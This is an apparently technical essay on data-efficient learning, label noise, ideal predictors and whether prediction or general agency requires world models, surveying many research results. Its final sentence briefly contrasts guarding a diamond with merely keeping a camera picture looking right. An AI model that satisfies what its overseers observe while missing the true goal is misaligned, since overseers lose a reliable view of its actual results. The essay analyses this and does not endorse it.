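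They also repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and estimated that, with unlimited data, the standard, regularised and ensemble recipes would all approach a loss between 1.89 and 1.96. Kim and colleagues note that this floor would be the entropy of text if the recipes predict optimally given infinite data and compute. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 19 times as much data. With 200 million tokens, even the limit of 3.17 is more than 1.2 above the floor. Some of that gap must come from missing data and some may come from poor use of the data, but the fit doesn't show how much comes from each.

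### Slowrun

In February 2026, the research lab Q Labs turned the problem into a public competition called *NanoGPT Slowrun*. Entrants train models on 100 million tokens of web text, and the entrant with the lowest loss on new text wins. One track has almost no compute limit. It allows 64 high-end chips for a week, about 100,000 times the compute of an ordinary single pass through the data.

| Date in 2026 | Loss | Main change |
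|---|---|---|
| 26 February | 3.402 | One network with strong regularisation |
| 27 February | 3.264 | Ensemble of eight networks |
| 7 March | 3.126 | Each network also learns from the previous one |
| 19 March | 3.045 | Larger networks that reuse some layers more often |
| 23 April | 3.001 | A larger ensemble and several design changes |

After the March record, Q Labs announced that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had used a tenth of the data to match what a standard model would achieve with a billion tokens.

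In June 2026, Mandal, Berman and colleagues reported a loss of 2.987 and a data saving of about 12.9 times in *q0*. Solomonoff induction inspired them to combine many networks instead of refining one. Training hundreds of networks from scratch would have taken a lot of compute, so they trained five and saved each one 96 times. Between saves, they raised the learning rate to push the network towards a different solution, then lowered it again. After a warm-up period, they also trained each version partly to imitate the one before. Finally, they combined the versions using weights chosen to give the best predictions on a small set of extra text.

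The resemblance to M is loose, because these weights depend on performance on held-out text and ignore program length. Using that text also means the amount of data was not strictly fixed. More passes through the data also brought diminishing returns. Mandal and colleagues had reached a loss of 3.003 with a total of 256 passes, and increasing the total to 960 lowered it by only 0.016.

The 12.9-fold saving isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17-fold saving, because Q Labs measures savings against an ordinary training run, while Kim and colleagues used a baseline that already had a tuned number of passes. Such savings also occur outside text. Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, trained models on scientific data using a recipe of repeated passes. These models matched baseline models trained on up to 56 times as much data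 for molecules, and 24 times as much for DNA and crystals.

### What a fitted limit implies for an ideal learner

A learner that makes the best use of its data should reach a loss at least as low as that of any real model trained on the same data. M's regret bound nearly guarantees this. Suppose the code for a training recipe takes 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits, and the recipe is rerun after every token to predict the next one. M's total loss would exceed the recipe's by at most about 800,000 bits, which is 0.004 bits per token over 200 million tokens.

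The experiments don't establish a lower limit on the loss. The estimated limit for a single network was 3.43, but ensembles trained on the same text got below it. An ideal learner might also get well below 3.17. The floor of about 1.9 is only the loss these recipes seem to approach with more data. As with noisy parity, some of the loss that remains for every fast learner could come from a rule that an unlimited learner would find.

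Vegesna and colleagues suspect that data efficiency could improve a lot. They estimate that a person learns from about 200 million tokens, while an example dataset for a large language model has 30 trillion, about 150,000 times as many. The comparison suggests that learners can get much more out of language than current models do. However, people also see, hear and act, and evolution has given them a strong inductive bias, so their learning doesn't show what is possible from 200 million tokens of text alone.

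A low average loss is also weak evidence that a learner has the right answers to questions that rarely affect the text. If the 200 million tokens included no physics or astronomy, hardly any of them would depend on whether Newton or Einstein was right, so a learner could have the wrong theory of gravity and still predict almost perfectly.

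## Random errors and consistent errors in training experiments

With enough data, a learner can average out random errors, but more data makes errors that follow a rule easier to learn. It therefore matters which kind is more common in real data. Researchers have studied both by training neural networks on data with known errors. These networks are not ideal learners, and some of their behaviour differs from what a perfect predictor would do with the same data.

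### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. One network still learned to reproduce all the training labels, but it was right on only 9.78% of new photographs, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network again reproduced all of them, and it was right on 86% of new photographs. A perfect score on the training data therefore doesn't show that a network has found a rule.

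When only some of the labels were random, the networks again fitted every label. Their accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the share of random labels rose, so they had learned the remaining signal along with the noise.

M gains nothing by memorising noise, so after training on enough random labels it would give each of the ten classes a probability of about 10% on a new photograph. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on the same random labels from different starting values. The networks' predictions came to agree on the training images, but on new images the networks, unlike M, grew more confident and disagreed more with each other. Networks trained on the true labels largely agreed on both the training images and new ones. Comparing several networks could therefore expose memorised noise, but probably not a consistent error, because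 they could all learn the same false rule.

### Learning from labels that are mostly wrong

Networks can find a rule even when random errors greatly outnumber correct labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled image, they added 100 images with random labels. About a tenth of the random labels were right by chance, so of every 101 images of a digit, about 11 had the correct label and about 10 had each wrong label. The best network still recognised 91% of new digits.

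About 89% of the labels in the digit experiment were wrong, which is close to the theoretical limit of 90%. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) considers K classes in which all wrong labels are equally likely. It proves that, with enough data, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten digits. At exactly 90%, every image would be equally likely to get any of the ten labels, so a network could learn nothing from the labels.

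Noisier labels require more data. Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. They also made some wrong labels more common than others. With 20 noisy labels per correct one, accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one.

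A network can even memorise wrong answers without losing the rule. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), Du, Mondorf and colleagues trained small language models on four-digit sums, 5% of which had wrong answers. Early in training, the models correctly solved almost all of the sums with wrong answers in the data, though they had never been shown the right ones. Later they memorised the wrong answers but still solved new sums almost perfectly. When a model was about to output a memorised wrong answer, the researchers could read the first digit of the right answer from one of its middle layers about half the time.

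Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found something similar when 80% of the training answers were wrong. The task was addition modulo 113, in which totals start again from 0 after 112. The network answered new sums poorly, but its neurons contained wave-like patterns that together carried out the addition. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron, the network answered new sums almost perfectly. However, they knew from earlier mathematical work what a solution would look like, and a method that didn't use this knowledge recovered less of the rule.

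Robustness also depends on how a model learns. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes its own solutions and gets a reward when the final answer matches a reference answer. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested five improved algorithms on data with wrong reference answers. When half of the reference answers were wrong, none of the five did better than the standard algorithm. On a difficult mathematics competition, performance began to collapse after 400 training steps, while a model trained on clean data kept improving.

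### Chess models that outplay their players

A learner that can average out random errors may do better than everyone whose work it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained language models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from the site Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. They never gave the models the board or the rules.

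A model that chooses each move as often as the players did can't beat the best of them on average, because its expected result is an average of theirs. The researchers proved this for an idealised case in which every player faces the same positions. But a model can also choose the move it considers most likely. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the other 60% divide evenly among ten blunders. Each blunder has a probability of 6%, so the model will play the best move every time. A setting called temperature controls this choice. At a temperature of one, the model chooses moves in proportion to their probabilities, and near zero it almost always picks the likeliest move.

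At a temperature near zero, models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not outperform those players. The researchers think this is because stronger players' mistakes vary less. Moves in common positions did vary less in the third dataset than in the other two, but three datasets are too few to confirm this explanation.

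Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using facts about fictional people and places. They simulated 100 writers who each knew a random 20% of the facts and had an independent false belief about each of the rest. On average, 20 writers therefore agreed on the right answer to a question, while the other 80 spread their answers over many wrong ones. A model trained on the writers' texts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. When it instead picked answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to the writers' 20%.

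Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people often share misconceptions, in which case the most common answer may be false. A model can still be accurate if people write more about subjects they know. In another experiment, the simulated writers had different areas of expertise and wrote mostly about them. With enough such writers, models became highly accurate even though each writer knew only a small fraction of the facts.

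### Contradictory solutions to the same problem

Krestnikov's pairs of right and wrong solutions provide the most direct comparison between random and consistent errors. A random error might change the last line of a solution from 2x + 15 to 2x + 11, while a consistent false rule might always expand a(b + c) as ab + c. The main models read text one character at a time and have between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

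A test that compares a model's probability for the right solution with its probability for one wrong solution is misleading when errors are random. Suppose half the solutions in the training data are right and the other half are split evenly among five wrong ones. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the right solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 10%. The right solution would have the higher probability in every comparison, even though the model favored it no more than the data did.

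Krestnikov's latest version therefore lists every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced. The score is the probability of the right solution divided by the total probability of the right solution and all the wrong ones. Half of the solutions in the data are right, so a model that matches the data scores exactly 50%. A perfect predictor would also score 50%, whether the errors were random or consistent.

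The table gives average scores as percentages. Krestnikov also trained models on a second dataset, in which each problem usually appears with only one solution, right or wrong.

| Parameters | Random errors, both solutions shown | Random errors, one solution shown | Consistent errors, one solution shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 50.2 | 47.3 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 57.6 | 49.2 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
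| 86 million | 59.0 | 59.4 | 50.1 |

When both solutions were shown, only the largest models preferred the right solution to random errors. The smaller models' low scores don't show that they preferred errors, because small models assign some probability to wrong solutions even when their training data contain none. In one control, models trained without any errors should have scored 100%, but those with 3.5 million parameters scored 64.1% and those with 86 million scored 99.7%. The experiment could therefore have missed a weak preference for the right solution in the small models.

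When both solutions were shown and the errors were consistent, the right solution scored only 43.5% to 48.8%. This apparent slight preference for the false rule is mostly an effect of length. The wrong solutions were on average 0.58 characters shorter, and each extra character slightly lowers the probability a model assigns to a solution. On problems where both solutions had the same length, the right one scored 46.7% to 49.3%.

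When models with 86 million parameters wrote their most likely solution, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with consistent errors. Matching the frequencies in the training data could produce this difference without any preference for truth. If half of the data are right and the wrong half is divided among many solutions, the right solution is the most common one, whereas a consistent error is as common as the right solution.

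Small changes in frequency can break that tie. The smallest models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Random errors can outnumber right solutions without having this effect. With four different random errors for every right solution, a model that reproduced the proportions in the data would score 20%, but the 86-million-parameter models scored 36.1%, and 31.4% on problems where the lengths matched.

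So the 59% preference for right answers over random errors is a bias of these networks, and an ideal learner would lose it as its forecasts approached the true frequencies. It could still find the right answers by picking the most likely solution to each problem, but this wouldn't work if a false rule were as common as the correct one.

### Errors that a model can predict

Krestnikov then trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and changed how the data chose among the wrong answers. In one version the choice was random. In another, a digit visible in the problem determined which of ten offsets to add to the right answer, so a model could learn to predict the error. In a third version the choice depended on the sum of all the numbers in the problem, which follows a rule too, but one that no model learned. The scores, again in per cent, were:

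| How the data chose the wrong answer | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| One consistent false rule | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| By one visible digit | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |
| By the sum of all the numbers | 56.1 | 54.8 | not tested | 53.2 | 54.6 |

The small advantage of right answers became a disadvantage when the models could learn the rule that determined each error. When the rule depended on two or three digits, it was harder to learn, and the scores were between 47.6% and 49.2%. A rule the models could not learn had the same effect as chance, as expected if noise depends on the learner's computing power. An ideal learner would eventually find that rule, so these errors would be consistent for it.

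A score below 50% doesn't prove that the models favoured the false system, because they may just have been less sure of the right answer. When Krestnikov compared the right answer only with the wrong answer that the rule selected, the right answer still had 65.1% of the probability at 474 million parameters, which means much of the remaining probability was on other wrong answers. The comparison is also less exact because the models in the first and third rows learned from different problems.

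### Why Krestnikov withdrew the evidence for compression

In the first version of the study, from March 2026, Krestnikov argued that training favours whatever makes the data shortest to describe. On this account, training favours truth over random errors because each error needs its own description, but it doesn't favour truth over a false rule that is just as short. The longer and more complicated a set of false rules is, the more training should favour the truth over it.

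The main evidence came from an experiment in which the wrong solutions in the training data followed false rules picked at random from a set of one or more. The smallest models preferred the right solution in 46.6% of comparisons with one false rule, 77.6% with two and 88.3% with ten. But each extra rule splits the wrong half of the probability among more solutions, so the right solution more easily beats any single wrong one. When Krestnikov counted all the wrong solutions together, the right solution's share fell from 47.9% with one rule to 38.7% with ten.

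A second experiment used false rules that store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. In models with 86 million parameters, the right solution's share against the single wrong solution in the data rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the rule got longer. Its share against all possible wrong solutions was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, so longer false rules did not increase the right solution's overall advantage. The first share rose only because the models became worse at predicting which wrong solution would appear.

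Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference for truth grows with the length of the false system's description. Compression could still explain the difference between random and consistent errors, because errors that a model can predict take fewer bits to store, but the experiments don't measure this directly.

The rule with one constant is also an exception to the main result. Although it is a single consistent rule, models of every size gave the right solution more than half of the probability, from 62.6% in the smallest to 55.6% in the largest. Consistency is therefore not always enough to make a false rule as probable as the true one, and Krestnikov leaves open which other properties matter.

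The results for consistent errors also hold for ordinary text. Models trained on the Wikipedia paragraphs with one fixed mapping of names preferred the true paragraph in 45.9% to 48.7% of comparisons. With random names, the figure was about 70%, but this means little, because there were so many possible false paragraphs that a model with no preference would score nearly 100%.

Real falsehoods often conflict with other data, but a false rule confined to one type of problem may not. Krestnikov added steps to the problems to check results against other parts of mathematics. Models trained with a consistent false rule then preferred the right solution in 70.9% of comparisons at the smallest size and 60.5% at the largest. This suggests that checks can expose a consistent error, but Krestnikov measured the effect only with the comparison that can overstate the preference for truth.

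### Labels from weaker teachers

Developers sometimes train a strong model, the student, on labels from a weaker model, the teacher. The student can become more accurate than its teacher, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student with 60% accuracy that learns from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reaches 75%. According to the paper, this happens because the two models have learned different things, so the student can combine its own knowledge with the teacher's.

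Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a simplified case mathematically and found that, with plenty of data, a student corrects its teacher's labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. Similarly, the models trained on sums first solved the wrongly labelled ones and later memorised the wrong answers.

A weak teacher's errors are often consistent. For example, a teacher that has mostly seen waterbirds in front of water may classify birds by the background. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies this kind of bias in 10 teacher-student pairs and proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. But confidence is an unreliable guide when the errors are consistent. *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that confidently wrong labels can make a student fail completely on a different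 kind of data. It also notes that students of weak teachers still do worse than models trained on true labels.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked out which of a teacher's errors a student inherits for linear learners, a simple class that includes many standard statistical methods. The student filters out the part of the teacher's error that it can't represent and inherits the rest in full. In one example, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

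A limited student sometimes avoids a teacher's consistent error because it is unable to copy the error. An ideal learner can represent every computable error, so it lacks this protection if it learns only to predict the teacher's labels.

Even unlimited unlabelled data may not show whether a student would improve on its teacher. Li and Cai describe two situations in which the teachers' answers, and everything else a learner can observe without true labels, are identical. In both, the student drops the same part of one teacher's answers because it can't represent that part. The dropped part is true in the first situation, so the student does worse than the teacher, but it is a mistake in the second, so the student does better. A learner would need some labels known to be correct to tell the two situations apart. Li and Cai proved that the number needed to choose between teachers depends on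 how much the other evidence leaves undetermined, not on how complex the student is.

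## Whether perfect prediction requires a world model

Du and colleagues trained small language models on faulty sums. The models could output a wrong answer while the first digit of the right one was still readable in a middle layer. A predictor's outputs therefore do not fully show what it represents. This matters for the claim that a learner that predicts human text perfectly must have a model of the world people write about.

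Researchers use "world model" for many things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists models of how an environment changes, video generators, and learned simulators, and adds that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. Here the term means an internal representation that captures the states and laws behind the data and supports predictions outside the data's distribution. For example, a learner with a model of the clerk who never carries could predict what the clerk would write after a lesson in carrying, even though the sheet contains no such answers.

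### The limit of text prediction

Janus compared a language model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern how any arrangement of matter changes over time, including arrangements that have never occurred. Similarly, a model that has learned the general rules behind text can continue a passage that nobody has written before. On this view, what a learner could get from a collection of texts is limited by what the texts together imply about the structure of the world, not by what the best-informed author knew. For instance, old harbour diaries and astronomical tables together contain evidence that the moon drives the tides, even if none of their authors noticed.

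Supporters of the view that perfect prediction requires a world model argue that text depends on the world. For example, people write "dogs are mammals" more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. Supporters conclude that a predictor that models text perfectly also models what the text describes.

The last step of the argument, from modeling the text to modeling the world, is the weak one. A perfect copy of an old map is a perfect model of the map, but it also reproduces any islands that don't exist. Some supporters accept that human text may fit other possible universes as well as ours, and that people have practical knowledge they never write down.

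Critics reply that a perfect predictor of human text would reproduce human error. Suppose 70% of the people who answer a question in writing repeat a myth and 30% give the truth. The best forecast gives the myth a probability of 70% and has an average loss of 0.88 bits. A predictor that gave the truth a probability of 99% and the myth 1% would have an average loss of 4.66 bits. If someone asks for the solution to an unsolved problem, the most likely continuation is a statement that nobody has solved it. That remains the best forecast even if the predictor could work out the solution.

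A cleverer prompt, such as the opening of a textbook from 2050, may not help, because a perfect predictor would take into account that such a text probably comes from a novelist or from someone testing a chatbot. Improving the predictor could even make its answers less accurate, because an ideal learner would lose the slight bias toward right answers that Krestnikov's networks had.

This reply is correct about the predictor's outputs, but it doesn't show what the predictor represents. If the collection also includes laboratory notebooks in which people test the myth, a perfect predictor has to forecast both what people believe and what the experiments show, so it needs some representation of the truth, even if it repeats the myth in most contexts. But if no text depends on a fact, perfect prediction doesn't require representing it.

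### The least that an optimal predictor must track

*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2001) gives an exact account of what prediction requires. It groups together all pasts that give the same probabilities for the whole future, and calls each group a causal state. An optimal predictor has to distinguish pasts in different causal states, because they require different forecasts at some point. It can ignore differences between pasts in the same state.

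Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the causal states, with the probabilities of moving between them, form the smallest model that predicts accurately, which they call the ε-machine. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) explains that the ε-machine's states store less information than those of any other optimal model, and that the current state and the next symbol determine the next state.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the small example of a source that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats this forever. The source is a hidden Markov process, meaning it moves between states an observer can't see and produces a symbol at each move. Its three hidden states are "about to produce the fixed 0", "about to produce the fixed 1" and "about to produce the random bit".

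A predictor with an exact model of the source still has to infer which state the source is in. Suppose it starts by giving each of the three states a probability of 1/3, and the first symbol is a 0. Beforehand, the chance of getting the fixed 0 was 1/3, and the chance of getting a random bit that came out 0 was 1/6, so the symbol is twice as likely to be the fixed 0. The predictor should therefore give a probability of 2/3 to the fixed 1 coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0 coming next. Such a distribution over hidden states is called a belief state.

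| Bits seen so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random bit is next | Chance that the next bit is 1 | Chance that the bit after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

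In three rows of the table, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the probabilities for the bit after it differ. A learner trained only to predict the next bit must still distinguish these cases, because the difference affects its prediction one step later. Prediction can also require keeping track of more possibilities than generation does. The source has three states, but a predictor needs seven different beliefs about them, four of which leave it uncertain which state the source is in.

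In this example the lasting causal states match the hidden states one to one, so a perfect predictor tracks what is happening inside the source. This isn't true in general, because infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process, as Shai and colleagues note. The office with one clerk and the office with ten have the same causal states, so those states carry no information about the number of clerks. *Causal blankets* (2020) adds that causal states are guaranteed to support conclusions about what would have happened otherwise only if the learner observes the whole system. When part of it is hidden, as in the two worlds with identical drug records, the states support only prediction.

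The theorem also does not show that an optimal predictor is built out of causal states. It gives the minimum memory an optimal predictor needs, but an ideal learner has no need to save memory. The learner could keep the entire past and calculate every forecast from scratch. Its forecasts would still distinguish the causal states, but it need not contain a compact summary of them.

### Belief states inside transformers

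Real networks have limited memory, and Shai and colleagues tested whether they form such summaries. They trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states and three symbols. The symbols never fully reveal the hidden state, so a predictor's belief about it keeps changing. Plotted in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state, these beliefs form a fractal.

The researchers then examined the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer. In this network the list had 64 entries. Using linear regression, they looked for the plane in this 64-dimensional space that best matched the correct beliefs, and the fractal appeared there. It emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared for inputs that the regression hadn't used. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, all the points collapsed to the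 centre of the triangle, so the regression alone had not produced the fractal.

Another process repeatedly generated two random bits, followed by a third that was 1 if the first two differed and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. A network that stored only next-bit forecasts would not have separated these states. Distances between correct beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's internal representations, while distances between next-bit forecasts accounted for 31%. The network had spread this information over several layers, and the last layer alone did not contain it.

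These results suggest that training a network to predict the next symbol can lead it to represent the state of the process that generates the symbols. But the processes were tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues point out that beliefs about a board game or ordinary language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network would have to compress them. They also did not test whether the network uses these representations to update its forecasts. And a network doesn't always need a linear representation, since someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the two-random-bits process perfectly without one.

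Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues later studied how a network's design affects its beliefs. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, they predicted the patterns in a transformer's intermediate layers by adding the limits imposed by its attention mechanism to the equations for optimal belief updates. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) notes that success on a synthetic language does not show that transformers track beliefs in a real one, and sets up a test with an eight-state hidden variable in text that reads naturally.

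*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes that analysing the ideal learner shows which states a trained transformer should recover, but not how the transformer will generalise to sequences outside its training data. The paper instead bases its hypothesis about unseen cases on the network's architecture. Even for the ideal learner, the loss doesn't constrain forecasts made after a sequence that has zero probability under the source, so only the prior determines them.

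### Learning meaning from assertions

For text, the hidden state includes what the words refer to, and some linguists doubt that a system can learn this from text alone. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. One of their examples was a system that reads program code but never sees a program run. Others objected that code often contains assertions, lines stating that two expressions have the same value. Because assertions are usually true, they carry information about what the code means.

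*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) turned this objection into a mathematical problem. The learner in the paper can look up whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and the answer is always correct. It must then produce a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't look up the answers, must be able to use these representations to determine whether two expressions have the same value in any given context.

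The learner can do this if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in sums of whole numbers. It goes through all strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value as the expression, and uses that string's position in that order as the representation. 2 + 6 and 4 + 4 then get the same number, because the search for each stops at the same string. The search always ends, since it will reach the expression itself if nothing earlier matches.

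But the learner can fail if an expression's value depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of programming languages, each with its own secret number m, which may be infinite. In every language, a function tests whether a number n given in the program is less than m. The learner has to find the contexts in which the function means the same as "true".

Suppose m is infinite, so the function is always true. The learner makes finitely many checks, the largest with n = 1,000, and every answer is "true". It would have received the same answers if m were 1,001, so it would have produced the same representations. But when m is 1,001, the function is false for n = 2,000. No algorithm can avoid this mistake for every language in the family.

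The theorem sets a strict standard, requiring the learner to finish after finitely many checks and then make no mistakes in any context. If n can't exceed a million, about 20 checks are enough, because each can halve the range of possible values for m. A learner that predicts with probabilities would also do well. For a source that produces programs and outputs in one of these languages, M's extra loss is at most the length of the source's description, which includes m. The theorem rules out certainty about infinitely many cases from finitely many, the same problem as with the ravens. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder.

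### Extracting entailment from an ideal language model

A learner with the exact probabilities of all texts can do more. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) studies entailment, in which one sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat", but not the reverse.

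They began with a very simple kind of speaker, who chooses at random among all the sentences that the speaker believes, with equal probability for each. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. Then x entails y if and only if

p(xy) = p(xx).

In other words, after saying x, the speaker is exactly as likely to say y as to repeat x. If y could be false when x is true, some speakers who say x would never go on to say y, so y would be less likely than a repetition of x.

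Suppose John has zero, one or two cats, a third of speakers believe each of these, and the only sentences are "at least one" and "at least two". At each step, a speaker either says a sentence they believe or stops, and each available option is equally likely. Only speakers who believe John has two cats can say "at least two", and they have three options at each step. The probabilities of "at least two, at least one" and "at least two, at least two" are therefore both 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. Because these are equal, the test correctly finds that "at least two" entails "at least one". "At least one, at least two" also has a probability of 1/27, but "at least one, at least one" has a probability of 13/108, more than three times as high, so the test finds that "at least one" doesn't entail "at least two".

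Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem for cooperative speakers, who follow the philosopher Paul Grice's principle of being informative without saying more than necessary. The probability that such a speaker produces a text rises with the information it gives a listener and falls with its cost, such as its length. If p(x$) is the probability that the whole text is x and nothing else, then x entails y if and only if

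p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

The right-hand side measures how likely a speaker who has just said y is to repeat it, compared with stopping. The repetition adds no information, so if the speaker is equally likely to add y after x, then x must already have conveyed everything in y. The theorem assumes that listeners fully absorb each sentence the first time. But Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that people do repeat themselves, in case the listener has misunderstood.

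They also proved a more general result with weaker assumptions about speakers. If any two candidate meanings would give at least one text different probabilities, then the probabilities of texts determine every relation between meanings. But the proof doesn't give a method for finding those relations, and there may not be a computable one.

Entailment is therefore identifiable from text under these assumptions. But Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting would take about 10^10 sentences, roughly the amount used to train GPT-3, and that ten-word sentences would take about 10^17. A language model could estimate the probabilities of rare texts instead of counting them, but the test depends on repeated sentences, which are so rare that errors in their probabilities hardly affect the loss. M has the same weakness, because its convergence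 theorem covers differences between probabilities, not the ratios that the test uses.

Merrill and colleagues trained simple models on up to 10 million texts from simulated cooperative speakers, who used an artificial language with seven possible utterances about three possible worlds. The models' probabilities predicted better than chance whether one utterance entailed another. A model that predicted each utterance from the previous two did better than one that counted whole texts, so the model's inductive bias affected how much data it needed.

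These theorems help answer Bender and Koller, but they don't show that a learner could tell which sentences are true. They assume that speakers say what they believe, and people can believe falsehoods. If everyone believed that Tokyo was the capital of France, an ideal language model could learn that "Tokyo is the capital of France" entails "France has a capital". Learning this would give it no further evidence about whether Tokyo was the capital.

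### Agents that can achieve many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger argument for world models, based on action. It proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, however its developers built or trained it.

Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. It can reach every state from every other. When it takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach this room, then press this button", or a choice between several such sequences. The number n is the goal's depth. Each goal has a best possible chance of success, and the agent's own chance must be at least 1 − δ times as high. From the agent's choices alone, one can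 then calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens 30% of the time. The robot must first either ring a bell or flash a light. If it rings the bell, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times in the next 50 attempts. If it flashes the light, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A competent robot flashes the light when k is small and rings the bell when k is large. An optimal robot switches at k = 15, which is 30% of 50, so we can infer the probability from the robot's choices even if we can't examine its internal workings.

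These goals have a depth of 101, because each attempt involves two sub-goals and the bell or light adds one more. If the robot is optimal, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 6.5 percentage points. If it achieves each goal only half as often as an optimal robot would, the limit is 9.2 points. An agent that reaches only 1% of the best possible success rate would have to encode the probability to within 6.5 points if it maintained that rate on goals of depth 10,001.

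Even an optimal agent can lack accurate knowledge of rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand attempts, the theorem would allow an error of 0.45 percentage points for the optimal robot, more than four times the true probability.

Richens and colleagues also proved that agents with only immediate goals need no world model, unlike agents whose goals have several stages. An agent can choose actions optimally for their immediate effects even when its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

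They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became able to achieve deeper goals.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and doesn't choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions. The result covers an agent that randomises only if it achieves more than half of the best possible success rate on each goal, because an agent that chose between the bell and the light by tossing a coin would achieve half without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes also showed that choices between two sequences of sub-goals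 are enough. For an agent that doesn't randomise, these choices give a more accurate estimate, with an error that shrinks in proportion to log n / n.

The extension to hidden states depends on how we define the goals. Cifuentes defines success by the true state of the environment, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If we define goals by what the agent observes, the theorem fails. If every state looked the same, an agent could be optimal for all such goals and know nothing about the states. An agent must be sensitive to where the diamond is to guard it successfully, but may not be if it only has to keep the camera picture looking right.

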